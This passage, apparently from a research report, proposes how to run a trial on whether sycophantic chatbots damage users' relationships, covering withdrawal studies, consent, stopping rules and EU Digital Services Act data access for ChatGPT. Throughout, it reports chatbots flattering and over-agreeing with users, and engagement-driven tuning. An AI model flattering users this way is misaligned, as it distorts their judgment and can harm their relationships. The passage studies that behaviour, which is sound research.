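Companies often release features to some users before others, and researchers could compare changes in the two groups. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI gave enhanced personalisation to Plus and Pro subscribers first, and Axios reported that free and business users would get it later. But people who pay for ChatGPT differ from people who don't, and their lives may have been changing in different ways already. The comparison would be much stronger if the company chose at random which accounts got a release first. Even then, the delay may last only weeks, after which there is no unexposed group. The May 2026 update, like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025, also changed several things at once, including accuracy and the use of emoji, so it would be hard to attribute a change in users' relationships to any one of them.

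Researchers can run withdrawal studies without the company's help, as Zhao and colleagues did. These studies can't separate the effects of sycophancy from those of the rest of AI use, but adding a group that uses a less sycophantic assistant during the break would help. Researchers could build that assistant on a commercial model, though it would lack the participants' chat histories.

Researchers could link chat logs to surveys by asking people to share their conversations and answer questions about their lives over several months. About three quarters of those who answered the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues shared data on how much they used ChatGPT, but fewer people might agree to share what they discussed. With the conversations, researchers could see whether a person's relationships tended to get worse after months in which the chatbot agreed with that person more. Even if they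 did, the reason might be that people seek more agreement when a relationship is already failing. Linked logs would be most useful for planning the trial, because they show how often sycophancy occurs in personal conversations and how much it varies between users.

### Consent and stopping rules

Companies can run A/B tests without telling individual users, but a year-long study of people's relationships should have their explicit consent. The researchers would tell participants that they might receive either of two versions with different conversational styles and that the study concerned their social lives, but not which version they had. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, most users did not notice how sycophancy affected the chatbot's responses, so many participants might never guess their version. Some probably would over a year, so the researchers could ask participants about this at the end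 and use the remedies for demand effects described earlier.

Informants would have to consent separately. The people participants talk about with the chatbot, such as a sister, would not have consented. Scoring the conversations automatically inside a secure system, with no researcher reading them, would reduce the intrusion on these people's privacy but not remove it.

A trial that reduces sycophancy is easier to justify than one that increases it, because the control group gets the product it would have used anyway and nobody gets a chatbot designed to flatter them more. But such a trial can't show what would happen if products became more sycophantic.

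The less sycophantic version could also cause harm; a grieving user, for example, might experience a more reserved reply as rejection. Both versions should respond the same way to signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. Participants should be able to leave their assigned version at any time, though the researchers would still analyse them in their original group.

An independent board should monitor the results as they come in, with a strict rule for when ordinary outcomes justify stopping the study. If the versions had identical effects, a board that checked the main outcome five times and stopped whenever p fell below 0.05 would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm. A single check halfway through, with a threshold of p < 0.005, would add very little to the risk of a false alarm.

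A cluster of severe events in one group, such as suicide attempts, should lead to an immediate review, even if the difference between groups is not yet statistically significant. If the board ended the comparison early, the researchers would move everyone to the safer version and continue the follow-up, because otherwise the study could not show whether any harm lasted.

### Who controls the data

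The company that runs the assistant controls its versions, which users get each one, and the logs, and it has a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI had optimised its chatbot specifically to increase interaction, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. A company with that goal has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its product damaging friendships.

For the results to be credible, outside researchers should register the analysis plan, keep the list of assignments, collect the surveys themselves and have the right to publish whatever they find. The company would have to agree to this arrangement and supply the two versions and the usage data. There is a precedent in social media research, where academics worked with Meta on an experiment to study the effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. Zhao and colleagues modelled their one-day control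 group on that experiment.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, approved researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, without needing an invitation from the company. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

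The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure for requesting company data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A national regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the request to the company, or longer if it gives reasons. It can require researchers to work in a secure environment. Commercial concerns may lead to tighter security conditions but are not an automatic reason for refusal.

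These rules now matter for chatbots because on 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties begin in January 2027 and clearly apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether they also cover ordinary chat, where people discuss their quarrels. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a system related to the search service, which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessment.

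The regulation lists A/B test results among the data that researchers can request. If the rules cover chat, researchers could ask how users responded to more and less sycophantic versions in tests that OpenAI has already run. But the law only gives access to data that a company holds, so researchers couldn't get measurements of friendships or apologies that OpenAI never took. They also couldn't use the procedure to make a company run a new experiment, so the proposed trial would still need OpenAI's cooperation. Without it, researchers could recruit users themselves and run the encouragement design, but they would need a sample about eleven times as large.
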